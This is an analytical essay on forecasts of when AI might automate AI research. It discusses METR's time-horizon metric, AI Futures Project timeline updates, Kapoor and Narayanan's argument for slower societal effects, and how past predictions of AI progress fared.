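Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel has also moved its date for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

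OpenAI has set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has not given a probability of meeting it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* traces the goal to a livestream in October 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman said then that it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI has since announced that it met the intern goal on time, based on its own measurements.

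Meeting the intern goal is some evidence that OpenAI can judge its progress a year ahead. But the company chose its own definition of an intern, which covers only well-defined tasks. The 2028 goal is also less demanding than the AI Futures Project's milestone, because OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision. The company could reach its goal while still depending on its staff to choose research directions.

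OpenAI might also decide to wait. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of automated coding have relied on METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human working time. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

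chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If b is 0.5, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

The horizon does not measure how long an agent can run. An agent might take twenty minutes to finish a task that would take a person 16 hours, or work for days on a task it never completes.

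METR introduced the 50% horizon in 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Mowshowitz's *AI #157* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours in February 2026. By then METR's task set was nearly saturated.

The AI Futures Project used to choose the horizon it thought an automated coder would need, then estimate the computing power and software efficiency needed to reach it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call this method serviceable but say it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will come faster than the last.

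Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. A work-year is about 2,000 hours. The time until AI reaches the required horizon is then:

| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 28 months | 21 months |
| 100 work-years | 54 months | 30 months |
| Unlimited | never | 40 months |

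The same starting measurement therefore gives dates more than two years apart, or no date at all, depending on assumptions it cannot test. This seems a more serious criticism than inaccuracy in the horizon itself. If the thirtyfold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and practice stays constant, it would delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, without changing the trend. A gap that widened as tasks became longer and vaguer would undermine the forecast much more.

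Supporters of the measure can reply that it still tracks real improvement and that forecasters who used it have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. The AI Futures Project has responded by adding other measures. Of these, it prefers coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Its forecasters subtract 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup, then estimate how long the remainder takes to double. When uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, then 3, then 5, the remainder doubles three times.

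Uplift relates more directly to the milestone but is harder to measure, because people misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The forecasters also use AI companies' revenue, which is easier to measure but less directly related to research.

### The case for slower effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan instead view AI as a normal technology, a category that for them includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species.

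Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient to harm from AI. They consider resilience the most neglected defence.

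In medicine, one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They therefore ask how testing could become faster, and consider computer simulation of trials and changes to regulators.

This argument is mainly about what happens after AI becomes more capable. It could be right even if AI automated all research at Anthropic in 2027, since hospitals, schools and courts would still take time to change. AI companies have similar delays, such as the code-review bottleneck at Anthropic, but a company with a few thousand employees can reorganise much faster than a health system.

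Kapoor and colleagues also see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks, so a forecaster who extends those results to predict when research will be automated may be measuring the wrong ability. The gap appeared in the CRUX evaluations, which Kirgis and colleagues designed to match the way many forecasts assume researchers will speed up their work, by handing whole projects to agents and judging the results.

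The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. CRUX has tested open-ended research only once. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would need to test successive models on both kinds of work.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect obstacles that nobody has noticed yet because they are not holding anything back. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives two past examples. Developers did not realise how important good practice environments for reinforcement learning would be until these environments proved useful for longer reasoning. Energy for data centres received little attention until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the centres. METR's search for bottlenecks at Anthropic could have missed an obstacle of this kind. However, AI progress continued in both cases, so unexpected obstacles may only slow it.

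### Whether training can improve judgement

AI became good at engineering partly because companies trained it on engineering tasks with checkable results. Companies may be able to train research judgement the same way. The essay on the CRUX results accepts that more targeted training or better scaffolds might overcome the agents' weaknesses, but leaves open how long this would take.

A company could use its past projects to train a model's research taste. It would show the model the state of a project at some moment, ask for the next step, and score the answer against what the researchers later learned. Anthropic has already done something close to this by comparing Claude's suggestions with its researchers' choices, although it used the comparison as a test, not for training. With enough examples, part of research taste would become a verifiable task. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #189* (2026)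 that AI is already good at the kind of research taste that people can measure.

One limit of this method is that the records include only what happened after the step researchers took, not what would have happened after the alternatives. Running the alternatives uses GPUs, and an experiment may take weeks to show whether an idea was good, while a programming exercise can be scored within seconds. Companies also have far fewer completed research projects than programming problems. Training might therefore improve small decisions, such as whether to stop a failing experiment, well before it improves the choice of a research programme.

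Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for optimism about training. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that he had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems. Some of these must have required ideas that no person had found, so training on checkable problems can produce originality. But a mathematician can state an open problem exactly and check the proof, so these results are weaker evidence about whether training can teach agents to decide what evidence would answer a loosely worded question, which is where the CRUX agents failed.

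### How earlier predictions turned out

Todd compared forecasts from recent years with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

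| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
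| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress that rest only on a feeling that AI is overhyped. It is less useful for predicting automated research, because most of the big underestimates concern tests and proofs, where success is easy to check. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. That fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that society changes more slowly than AI's capabilities do.

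The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The November claim that reality is five months ahead of the scenario concerns only the speed-up caused by AI. The scenario could therefore have overestimated the general pace of capabilities progress and underestimated how much AI speeds up research.

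Ryan Greenblatt expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up in 2026, which now looks too low beside the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive. He could still be right if the true figure is near the lower end of METR's range.

The CRUX coauthors underestimated how well their agents would do the engineering and were more hopeful about the research. Their engineering forecast was more clearly wrong, because two rejections are quite likely even at the 30% chance of success they gave the research.

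### Repairs, launches and evidence to watch for

Neither side gives much weight to agents' ability to troubleshoot computing environments and launch training runs. None of the AI Futures Project's methods uses repairs or launches as a separate input. Repairs and launches probably raise the productivity gains that staff report and the share of tasks Claude leads, but the predicted dates depend mainly on research taste. Kapoor and colleagues already accept that agents can do the engineering.

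Launching training runs matters more as a requirement for automating research. A company could not rely on AI researchers alone if they needed a person's help to start most experiments, and OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of launches unaided. A rate still below, say, 60% in late 2027 would be evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving that year, unless company rules requiring human approval explained the shortfall. A rate near 100% would remove this obstacle but would not show that the agents were choosing good experiments.

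A steady rate of progress would be stronger evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast. Its methods that extend recent growth could allow for steady progress until late 2027, but the full model's median date is February. If Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice the old rate next autumn, with people still supplying most of the main ideas, the filtered model would look badly wrong. A missed date would be weaker evidence if companies had deliberately slowed down, because the forecast assumes they will not.

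Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with better models and scaffolds. If agents took on a dozen new research questions and the original authors accepted their papers about as often as conferences accept human ones, it would be hard to maintain that agents lack the judgement for open-ended research. If agents still failed such tests but made progress several times faster than today's, that would count against the separate claim that improvement on verifiable tasks cannot produce explosive progress. Neither result would count against their view of society. Evidence against that view would have to come from outside the laboratories, for example if hospitals or government agencies changed how they work within months of a jump in AI's abilities.
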